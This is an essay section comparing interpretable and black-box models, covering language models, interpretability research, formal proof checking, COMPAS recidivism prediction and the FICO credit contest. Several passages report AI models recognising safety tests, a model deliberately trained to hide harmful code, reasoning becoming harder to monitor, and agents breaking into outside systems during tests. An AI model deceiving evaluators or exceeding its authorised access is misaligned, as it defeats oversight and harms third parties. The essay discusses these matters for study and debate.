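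The One Billion Word Benchmark, which Ciprian Chelba and colleagues published in 2013, allows a fair comparison because every model trains on the same text. A 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6 on it, and in 2019 the neural network Transformer-XL reached 21.8. On average, then, the network assigned the correct word about three times as much probability. This advantage multiplies with every word, so the network would assign a typical 20-word sentence about seven billion times as much probability. Engineers relied on *n*-gram models for speech recognition and machine translation for decades and worked hard to improve them, so neglect doesn't explain the gap.

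Even so, perplexity understates the difference. A 5-gram model can't answer a question about a paragraph, because it predicts each word from only the previous four. In 1996 William McCune's EQP, a readable program that searched for proofs using explicit rules, settled an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. But EQP needed the problem in formal notation, and no readable system can take a request in ordinary English and return a working program or a proof of a new theorem.

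Opaque models can now complete some long tasks and solve very difficult mathematics problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set. There is no interpretable system to compare on either measure, so nobody can quantify the gap between opaque and interpretable models.

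### Readable language models

Liu and colleagues tested how well counting could work with modern amounts of text. They indexed five trillion tokens and removed the limit on the length of the context. Their model finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in its collection, then counts what follows it there. To do this quickly, it keeps a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds.

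Using a collection of 360 billion tokens, this model gave the correct next token in human-written text a probability above one half in 47% of cases. A 5-gram model trained on the same collection did so in 29%. The new model was good at finishing long words and common phrases, and poor at recalling facts. It often gives the correct token a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues did not compute it. Instead, they mixed the model's probabilities with those of neural networks. This lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 70B, a large network from Meta, from 4.65 to 3.95. Counting therefore improves a black box's predictions but does not come close to replacing it. Even the mixture wasn't ready to write text, because the counting model sometimes produces a completely irrelevant word, and the rest of the passage then goes wrong.

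Another approach is to keep the network but make it base its predictions on concepts people can read. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the system scores the input on a list of named concepts, and another part calculates the answer from those scores alone. To decide whether a film review is favourable, for example, the system might score the review's remarks on the acting and the plot, then add up the scores with fixed weights. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such models often lose accuracy because the list leaves out something relevant. The scoring can also be opaque. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), which extended the method from classifying text to generating it, describes an earlier system that had GPT-4 score the concepts. A person could follow the final sum but not how GPT-4 arrived at the scores.

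Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has taken this approach furthest. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its model Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights. They first built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". Then they inserted a concept module just before the step where the network scores each possible next token. The module rewrites the network's internal state as a sum of three parts:

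state = labelled concepts + concepts the model discovered for itself + residual

The last step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions from the parts. If the word "ballot" has a score of 2.8, a user might find that 2.0 came from "state elections", 0.5 from other concepts and 0.3 from the residual. Users can also change the output by turning a concept up or down, without retraining the model.

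A summary on the company's website by Guide Labs (2026) compares Steerling-8B with ordinary networks of similar size:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 times | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 times | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 times | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 times | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 times | 60.4 |
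| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 times | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B is roughly 10% below the average of the others, though almost 16 points below the best of them. These models differ in their training data as well as their design, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test of this by training networks of many sizes with and without the module. They found that it added a small penalty that stayed the same as they used more computing power. If that holds for the largest models, this kind of interpretability would reduce their performance only slightly. So far the evidence comes from the company itself, and all the models in the table are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

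It is less clear how much a user of Steerling-8B can understand. Guide Labs reports in its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from the concept module. But that share includes about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered without labels supplied in advance. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no real effect on its output. The design partly addresses this, because the concept scores feed directly into the output. But the network could still use the score for "state elections" to carry other information, which would make the label misleading. The module also doesn't show how the billions of weights before it produced that score. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

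Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to a great many others, which is a large part of why nobody can follow it. The researchers trained small networks on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, leaving what is called a circuit.

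One task was to close a string of text with the correct quotation mark, since Python requires a string that opens with a double mark to end with one. The circuit works as follows:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark.
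3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string, which makes the matching mark the most probable next token.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A lawyer could learn to follow it, much as she could follow Rudin's four-line rule list.

Another circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and correctly predicted that the network would then close nested lists wrongly. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found this weakness by studying how the network works, whereas researchers had to train an adversary to find one in KataGo.

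Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Explaining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. On their tasks, however, circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the surviving weights have a meaning of their own, unlike weights in ordinary networks. The extra computing power needed to make a language model transparent therefore depends heavily on what people want to read. Listing the concepts behind a prediction seems to need little, but explaining the computation itself has so far required networks that use hundreds of times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

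Conjecture, an AI company in London, wants to leave the networks opaque but use them for less. Programmers would write most of a system as ordinary code and use a language model only for small steps that code can't do. The company was inspired by Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes short programs for tasks such as mining coal instead of controlling the game directly, and later programs can reuse earlier ones. People can read these programs, test them and delete the bad ones. AlphaGo has a similar structure, with a readable search that uses an opaque network.

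Voyager also illustrates a problem with the plan, because its collection of programs began sensibly but filled up with narrow, overlapping ones, including a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. A thousand readable programs can be as hard to follow as a rule list with a million lines. Conjecture hopes that better programming tools will keep the code manageable. It also proposes training language models on patterns without facts, so that developers could add knowledge piece by piece and observe the effects, but it considers this too expensive for now. The plan limits what a black box can affect, but each call to a language model is still opaque.

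### Reading a network after training

Since the most capable models are ordinary networks, many researchers study those directly. One obstacle is that a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, by training a second network to substitute for part of it. The second network imitates the model's neurons using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the passages that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers then drew a graph of which features influenced which others and, eventually,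 the output.

When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. This suggested that the model identified the state first, but the graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers also tested the original model. When they suppressed its Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento. In another example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for that word were active before the line began, and suppressing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

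These results contradict the idea that a language model only looks one word ahead, but they cover little of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute model doesn't match the original exactly, and it doesn't explain the attention heads, whose behaviour the researchers copied from the original for each prompt. Anthropic adds that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. A model that works on a problem for hours may produce many thousands of words.

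In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a quicker and rougher method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in the network's internal state at one layer affects the words it produces then or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting table of numbers, which they call the Jacobian lens, converts any internal state at that layer into a ranked list of the words that state tends to make the model produce. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

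The lens can reveal things that developers want to know. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists, a sign that the model had identified the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed those internal states, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. In a model they had deliberately trained to write harmful code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". A safety team could use such words as a warning without a complete account of the network. But a list without alarming words is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the lens only handles concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the network's activity lies outside what the lens can show, and that the model still writes fluently when they suppress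 the part it does show.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. But a model can produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so the text is a kind of post-hoc explanation even though it comes before the answer. It may also be getting less useful. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

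In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that understanding how AI models work is urgent. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his remark that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He expected extremely capable systems as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about systems that would be central to the economy and national security. A model that had learned to deceive its developers could behave well during tests, so the tests might not reveal the deception. He wanted a kind of brain scan for AI that could reliably detect most such problems by 2027. He also pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of some useful work, such as mortgage decisions, where the law can require an explanation.

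Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that this kind of research will succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to other complex systems, such as the weather, that nobody understands by tracing every part. They think an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much information. They also point to a decade of disappointing results, including Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, the technique that Biohub later used on its protein network. DeepMind cut back that work after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. They would rather study patterns across the whole network, as psychologists can study memory without following single neurons.

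The evidence so far mostly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott about complete explanations. Even Gao and colleagues, who produced some of the most complete ones, accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. But Amodei's brain scan doesn't need to explain everything, just as a doctor can find a tumour without a theory of the brain. The Jacobian lens is a modest step towards such a scan. Nobody knows how often it would miss a dangerous model, because researchers have mainly tested it on problems they already knew about or had created themselves.

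### Which outputs people can check

Language models are unusual because the same network produces some outputs that a computer can check perfectly and others that nobody can check.

Formal proofs are the best case for using a black-box language model. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for spelling out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Experts can examine the kernel, so if it accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because a correct proof might cover only even numbers when the intended result was about all numbers.

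In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them come with Lean proofs, so the model's opacity is no obstacle to establishing that those results are true. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. A mathematician has to read their arguments, which can take weeks, and an opaque model can produce manuscripts much faster than people can read them. Duede's defence of black boxes applies to both groups, but it doesn't cover anyone who relies on an unformalised result before somebody has checked it.

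Computer code is almost as good, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A program that sorts a thousand lists correctly may still fail on an empty one. Tests are weaker still if the code's author hides something, as the model that Gurnee and colleagues trained to write harmful code in effect did. But code has another advantage: people can read it. A black box can write a transparent program, which may then run for years without the model. Users lose this advantage if they accept code faster than anyone reviews it.

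Advice is much harder to check. A user can look up a citation or redo a calculation, but can't look up whether to take a job. The consequences may take years to appear, and the user never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Someone who knew enough to judge the advice would often not have needed to ask. Large studies can compare how people fared when they followed a model's advice and when they didn't. That would establish an error rate, like the one for AlphaFold's confident residues, but no particular person could learn from it whether the advice was good for them.

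Autonomous action is the worst case, because it may do harm before anyone checks it. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent deletes a database, someone who reviews the action afterwards can't undo it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests.

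These were, in the immediate sense, failures of containment rather than understanding. An agent with no connection to the outside world can't attack anybody, and people can disconnect it without understanding its weights. People contain many dangerous things that they understand poorly, as molecular biologists did with recombinant DNA. But people decide how much containment they need by predicting what might happen, and nobody could read the networks to find out what the agents would attempt. Containment also gets harder as agents become more useful, since most valuable work requires access to real systems. A company can seal off an agent during a test, but not when the agent's job is to manage the company's email. Developers would then have to rely on the agent's good behaviour. Their evidence for that is mostly test results, and an average over many tests is weak evidence about a rare but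 severe failure.

### Does prediction explain language?

Language models have also revived an old argument about what science is for. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical, although neither had probably ever appeared in an English text. Chomsky concluded that grammar couldn't be a matter of statistics, since a statistical model would have to treat both strings as equally improbable.

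At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who use statistical methods to imitate behaviour without trying to understand it. The following year, he described to The Atlantic a physics department replaced by a huge collection of videos of what happens outside the window, which a computer used to predict the next scene. The computer might predict far better than any physicist, he said, but it would not be doing physics.

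Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied to the MIT remarks in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), a title he borrowed from Breiman. He pointed out that Chomsky's example fails. In 2000 Fernando Pereira had trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times as much probability as the ungrammatical one. The model grouped words that occur in similar contexts, so it could recognise a familiar pattern in unfamiliar words. Norvig also argued that language is too messy for a few elegant rules and that describing the facts accurately is a large part of science. He accepted that nobody can understand a model with billions of weights by inspecting them one at a time, but thought researchers could still learn from where it succeeds and fails, and how quickly it improves with more data.

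Norvig was right about the example, but it doesn't refute Chomsky's wider point. Pereira's model separated the two strings using statistics, which refutes the claim that this is impossible, but it didn't show that people separate them in the same way.

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, went much further in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023). Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless they are born with some of its principles. Piantadosi replied that large language models have mastered grammar even though nobody built such principles into them. He also thinks the models are scientific theories, and better ones than linguists have produced, because they make precise predictions about almost any sentence. He notes that meteorologists take a simulation of a hurricane seriously even though they can't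 summarise it in a few rules.

Several linguists responded within months. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), stressed that children learn from far less language than these models do. A child may hear about 100 million words by adolescence, while Steerling-8B, a lightly trained model by current standards, learned from more than a trillion tokens. Roni Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), objected that the models fail to distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones. People can tell that a long, strange sentence is grammatical, but a model has only one probability to represent both likelihood and grammaticality. Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont, in *Modern Language Models Refute Nothing* (2023), made the more basic objection that Piantadosi treats good predictions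 as explanations.

The hurricane comparison helps Piantadosi less than he suggests. Meteorologists wrote the equations in their simulations and know what each one stands for, so a hurricane simulation is closer to the physics programs that fold small proteins than to AlphaFold. His argument about learning is stronger. If a network with no built-in grammar can learn grammar from text, then anyone who said this was impossible was wrong. But the amount of text matters, because Chomsky's argument was about children, who encounter far less language than language models do.

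In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues made a more testable claim in *The New York Times*: language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and so can't tell us anything about what makes human language special. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small networks on English and on altered versions of it, such as one with the words of each sentence shuffled. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently, which counts against the claim, at least for the artificial languages tested. Linguists could run this experiment without understanding the networks, as Norvig had suggested.

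Researchers would need to know a network's method to decide whether it resembles the human one. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a small example of what that would involve. The network keeps track of nesting by taking an average, so it makes more mistakes as a list gets longer. A psychologist could test whether people make the same mistakes when they read long nested sentences. If they didn't, the network would be a poor theory of how people handle nesting, however well it predicted the next bracket.

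## Recidivism and credit scoring

Courts estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and banks estimate whether a borrower will stop paying. Both usually work from tabular data, with columns such as age or number of late payments. Transparent methods did much worse than deep learning at Go and language, but they have roughly matched black boxes at predicting rearrest and default in several published comparisons. Where that holds, nobody can defend the black box by saying that no transparent method could have done as well.

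### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that transparent models don't have to be less accurate. On tabular data, she says, complex methods such as neural networks often do no better than simple ones once the columns are properly prepared. She criticizes a 2016 DARPA chart that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and its curve doesn't come from an experiment.

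She also thinks that many comparisons are unfair to readable models. People often use CART to represent decision trees, though this 1984 program chooses a tree's questions one at a time and never goes back to replace a bad one. On an artificial test problem from Rudin and colleagues, CART grew a tree with 16 endpoints that was right in 69.4% of new cases. A recent algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size found one with nine endpoints that was right in 73.2%. Some of the accuracy that people think they lose by insisting on a readable model may be lost because they use an old algorithm.

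She then argues that explaining a black box afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation can be wrong about how the model works. Chen, Lin and others give an example in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). A credit agency may congratulate a customer on using little credit and also warn him that having fewer than five open accounts makes him look risky. Both messages may be accurate summaries of the same secret formula, but he can't tell from them whether he should open more accounts or what else would raise his score.

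Finally, Rudin argues that transparency can make a model more accurate. Researchers usually compare algorithms on a fixed set of data, but analysts in real projects look at the results, correct the data and try again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made much more progress by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and their most accurate models were small and readable.

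The grid project is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because a team with a black box might have found some of the same errors by studying the model's worst predictions. But it is plausible that an interpretable model makes errors easier to find, and a contest on fixed data can't measure that benefit.

Rudin accepts that transparent models take extra work to build. Finding the best small model can be computationally very hard, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what counts as readable. Many organisations don't employ anyone who can do this. Companies also have little reason to try, since it is difficult to charge for each use of a formula that fits on an index card.

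### COMPAS and the rule list

Statistical prediction of reoffending is nearly a century old, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), and judges in many countries use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and probation. Rudin proposes replacing COMPAS, the best-known example, with her four-line rule list, which has only three inputs.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the paper that describes CORELS, compares rule lists with COMPAS on records of 6,907 people from Broward County. The researchers repeatedly built a list from nine-tenths of the records and tested it on the rest. The lists were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS about 66.0%, a difference of three or four people in a test set of 692, which is too few to matter.

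Neither COMPAS nor the rule list is very accurate. About 46% of these people were charged with a new crime within two years, so predicting that nobody would be charged would be right 54% of the time. Both methods improve on that by about 12 percentage points but are still wrong for one person in three.

This comparison doesn't test deep learning, though, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys without using machine learning. A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid is more useful here because it included a more complex learned model. On the Broward County data, a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A nonlinear support vector machine with seven inputs did no better than the simple formula. Dressel and Farid don't belong to Rudin's group, so their result gives her claim some independent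 support.

Rudin's most memorable objection to COMPAS concerns typing errors. In slides for a talk, Rudin supposes that staff enter 137 answers by hand for each defendant and get 1% of them wrong. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75

With the rule list's three inputs, the chance would be about 3%. Her example of the harm this can do is Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole after a mistake in his COMPAS score. He knew which answer was wrong, but he couldn't show how much the error had affected the result because the formula was secret.

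The 75% figure probably exaggerates the danger, because the error rate is an assumption and many errors would be too small to change a decision. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, said in 2018 that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the survey assesses what help a person needs. If each of those inputs is a single typed answer, the chance of an error in the score falls to about 6%. But outsiders can't check Equivant's statement because they can't see the formula. If the model were a published rule list, anyone could count its inputs.

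Secrecy also prolonged a dispute about race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not charged again, it rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The journalists then fitted a linear formula to the COMPAS scores. Race still mattered in that formula after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

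Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, challenged this conclusion. They found that COMPAS scores don't appear to fall linearly with age. A linear formula that misdescribes the effect of age can attribute some of it to race if defendants of different races differ in age. After subtracting a curved age effect from the scores, they could predict the remainder about equally well with or without race. ProPublica's formula was in effect a post-hoc explanation of a black box, and it may have relied on race when the black box didn't.

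Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model based on age alone was just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They neither proved that COMPAS ignores race nor removed the difference in error rates. Publishing a formula therefore doesn't make it fair, but it lets people argue about its fairness without first having to reconstruct the formula.

Reading a published model can also reveal faults that its overall accuracy hides. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) describes two sets of rules for the Broward County data. One was right 67.2% of the time, but its error rates for two groups of defendants differed by 20 to 22 percentage points. For the other, the researchers required similar error rates, which reduced the difference to less than 4 points and the accuracy to 65.1%. Neither set predicted that any Black woman would reoffend, so both missed every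 one who did, even though their overall error rate for Black women was lower than average. Anyone can see this by reading the rules, whereas an analyst with a black box would have to test that group separately to discover it.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces America's most widely used credit scores, held a contest in explainable machine learning. It supplied about 10,000 anonymous applications for loans secured on a home, each with 23 columns of credit history. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their predictions. About half of the borrowers fell that far behind.

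The entry from Duke, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, was a readable model that works in three steps:

1. Divide each column into ranges and give each range a number of points. One column is an "external risk estimate", which summarises several other signs of risk. An estimate below 64 adds 1.80 points, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.09.
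2. Sort the columns into ten related groups, such as those about the length of the credit history. Add up the points in each group and convert the total into a probability of default.
3. Multiply the ten probabilities by fixed weights, add them together and convert the sum into a final probability.

The researchers also required some of the points to change only in a sensible direction, so that, for example, a longer credit history could never make an applicant look riskier. The model resembles a small neural network with most of its connections removed. Each of the ten units in its middle layer has a meaning, and a loan officer can look up how much each one contributed to a prediction.

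In their later paper, Chen and colleagues compared this model with others, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn. They reported both accuracy and AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to one who didn't. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The models in this table all used columns that the researchers had already divided into ranges:

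| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's model with ten groups | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Same idea without the groups | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Apart from the random forest, the models are practically tied, since each one's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between parts of the data. Preparing the columns mattered more than choosing an algorithm. Dividing the columns into ranges added 3.2 points to logistic regression's original accuracy of 69.9% and 2.3 points to XGBoost's 70.9%.

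These results show some sign of the accidental favouritism that Efron warned about. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* reports 73.1% accuracy for a random forest on the same FICO data, more than three points higher than the Duke team found. The two teams prepared the data differently, so both figures may be correct. But such a large difference between two tests of the same method is a good reason not to take small gaps between models seriously. Even at 73.1%, the forest is no more accurate than Duke's readable model.

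IBM's entry was simpler still. It used a method from Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, which searches for rules that are both accurate and short. It predicted that an applicant would repay if either of these was true:

- The applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and revolving debt of no more than 63% of the credit limit.
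- The applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 76, and revolving debt of no more than 78% of the credit limit.

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that these rules were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The rules won IBM first place. FICO's evaluators showed each entry's explanations to data scientists and asked them to guess what the model would predict. Accurate guesses counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This is a sensible test of whether people can follow a model, but IBM's victory isn't evidence that its rules would make better lending decisions. Two rules are also a crude way for a bank to rank applicants, because they only sort people into two groups. When Chen and colleagues tested IBM's method, its AUC was just 0.621.

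The rules are also less transparent than they look, since both depend on the external risk estimate. An applicant who fails them because of a low estimate still has to find out how it was calculated.

Duke's entry won a separate recognition award. Rudin later wrote that FICO had told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, which she took as proof of blind belief in the trade-off. The paper she and her colleagues wrote at the time says, more mildly, that the guidelines asked for explanations but not necessarily for a model that people could read in full. It also suggests that a company may prefer to keep its formula secret even if a readable one exists.

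### The Rashomon set

Rudin uses Breiman's Rashomon effect to explain why readable models do so well on tabular data. She calls the collection of nearly best models the Rashomon set. For some small tolerance ε, it contains every model *f* with

error(*f*) ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read, though a particular set might contain only complicated models, or its one simple model might be very hard to find. She suspects that large sets are common, because quite different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data.

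Random noise in the outcomes is one reason for the set of near-best models to be large. Suppose that a complicated model would be right in 90% of cases and a simple one in 80% if the outcomes depended only on the recorded columns. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complicated model will be right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases and the simple one in 62%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so with a tolerance of five points the simple model joins the set. Noise also makes complicated models riskier to train, because they have more ways to fit accidents in the data. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Lesia Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues argue that analysts respond to noisy data by restricting themselves to simpler kinds of model, and that a larger share of those models is close to the best.

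Recidivism data are very noisy, because whether the police arrest someone next year depends on whom he meets, whether he finds work and where officers patrol. A table of ages and prior offences includes none of this. Go has no such noise, because the position determines the result under perfect play. The Rashomon set therefore helps explain why simple models did so much better at recidivism than at Go.

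However, the tie between models applies to a given set of columns, and apparent noise may only be missing information. A bank with every transaction in an applicant's account could predict some defaults that look random in FICO's 23 columns. Those transactions would form a long sequence in which a single purchase means little, and a neural network might well regain its advantage there.

A large Rashomon set also raises a fairness problem that transparency doesn't solve. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* prints two lists that CORELS found for predicting reoffending in Broward County. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would be predicted to reoffend under one list but not the other. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* also notes that small changes in the training data can change its rules. If several models are equally accurate, a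 defendant may reasonably ask why the court picked the one that counts against him. He can at least ask this if the list is published, but he may never learn that there was a choice if the model is a black box.

### Larger comparisons

COMPAS and the FICO contest are only two cases, and Rudin and her colleagues supplied much of the evidence about them. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* compares a random forest with its own rule-learning method and five other readable methods on 16 tabular datasets, on subjects from heart disease to bank marketing.

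The forest was more accurate than the paper's own method on 11 of the 16 data sets, by at most 3.6 percentage points. Compared with the best readable method for each data set, it was more accurate on ten, by at most 2.1 points. The second comparison slightly favors the readable methods, because it chooses the best one after seeing the results. The forest may also have been poorly tuned, since on one data set it scored 86.2% when a readable method scored 96.9%. So black boxes are probably slightly more accurate on many tables, and banning them would mean losing some accuracy.

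Some of the readable models in that comparison would also be hard to read. On census data on incomes, the most accurate readable method was right 83.6% of the time, but it used about 133 rules and conditions on average. Another method needed only 15 and was right 83.0% of the time. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy and size almost always trade off, especially for very small models. They deny only a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The distinction is fair, because a model can be readable without being as short as possible, but it becomes less convincing as the list of rules gets longer.

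For a long time, deep networks were not even the best black boxes for this kind of data. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared them with tree-based methods on 45 medium-sized data sets. The tree-based methods generally won, with less computing power. Deep learning's success with images and language therefore didn't carry over to tables, which is a problem for anyone who wants to generalise from that success. The winners were large ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost, which nobody can read either, so the result doesn't show how well a short list of rules would have done, although people sometimes cite it in favour of transparency.

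Andrew Bell and colleagues questioned both sides' assumptions in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They built readable and black-box models for two public policy problems and tested how well people understood them, for instance by asking participants to predict a model's output or name its most important input. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, as Rudin would expect. But people did not understand the supposedly readable models any better than the black boxes with explanations. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information about a model may have confused the participants.

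This finding is awkward for Rudin, but it concerns what people grasp in a short test. Someone who fails to predict a rule list's output can still go back and work through the list, and a defendant's lawyer has a strong reason to do so. A lawyer who works just as hard on a black box with an explanation attached learns only what the explanation contains, which may be wrong. Still, the result is a reason to check whether users can read a model, rather than assume they can because of its type.

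A newer kind of black box may widen the gap again. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. Older methods have to be trained from scratch on each new data set, whereas TabPFN takes in a table of known cases along with the new ones and predicts the missing outcomes in a few seconds without changing its weights, much as a language model continues a text. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, about the size of FICO's data set, it beat XGBoost and similar methods, even after those had been tuned for hours.

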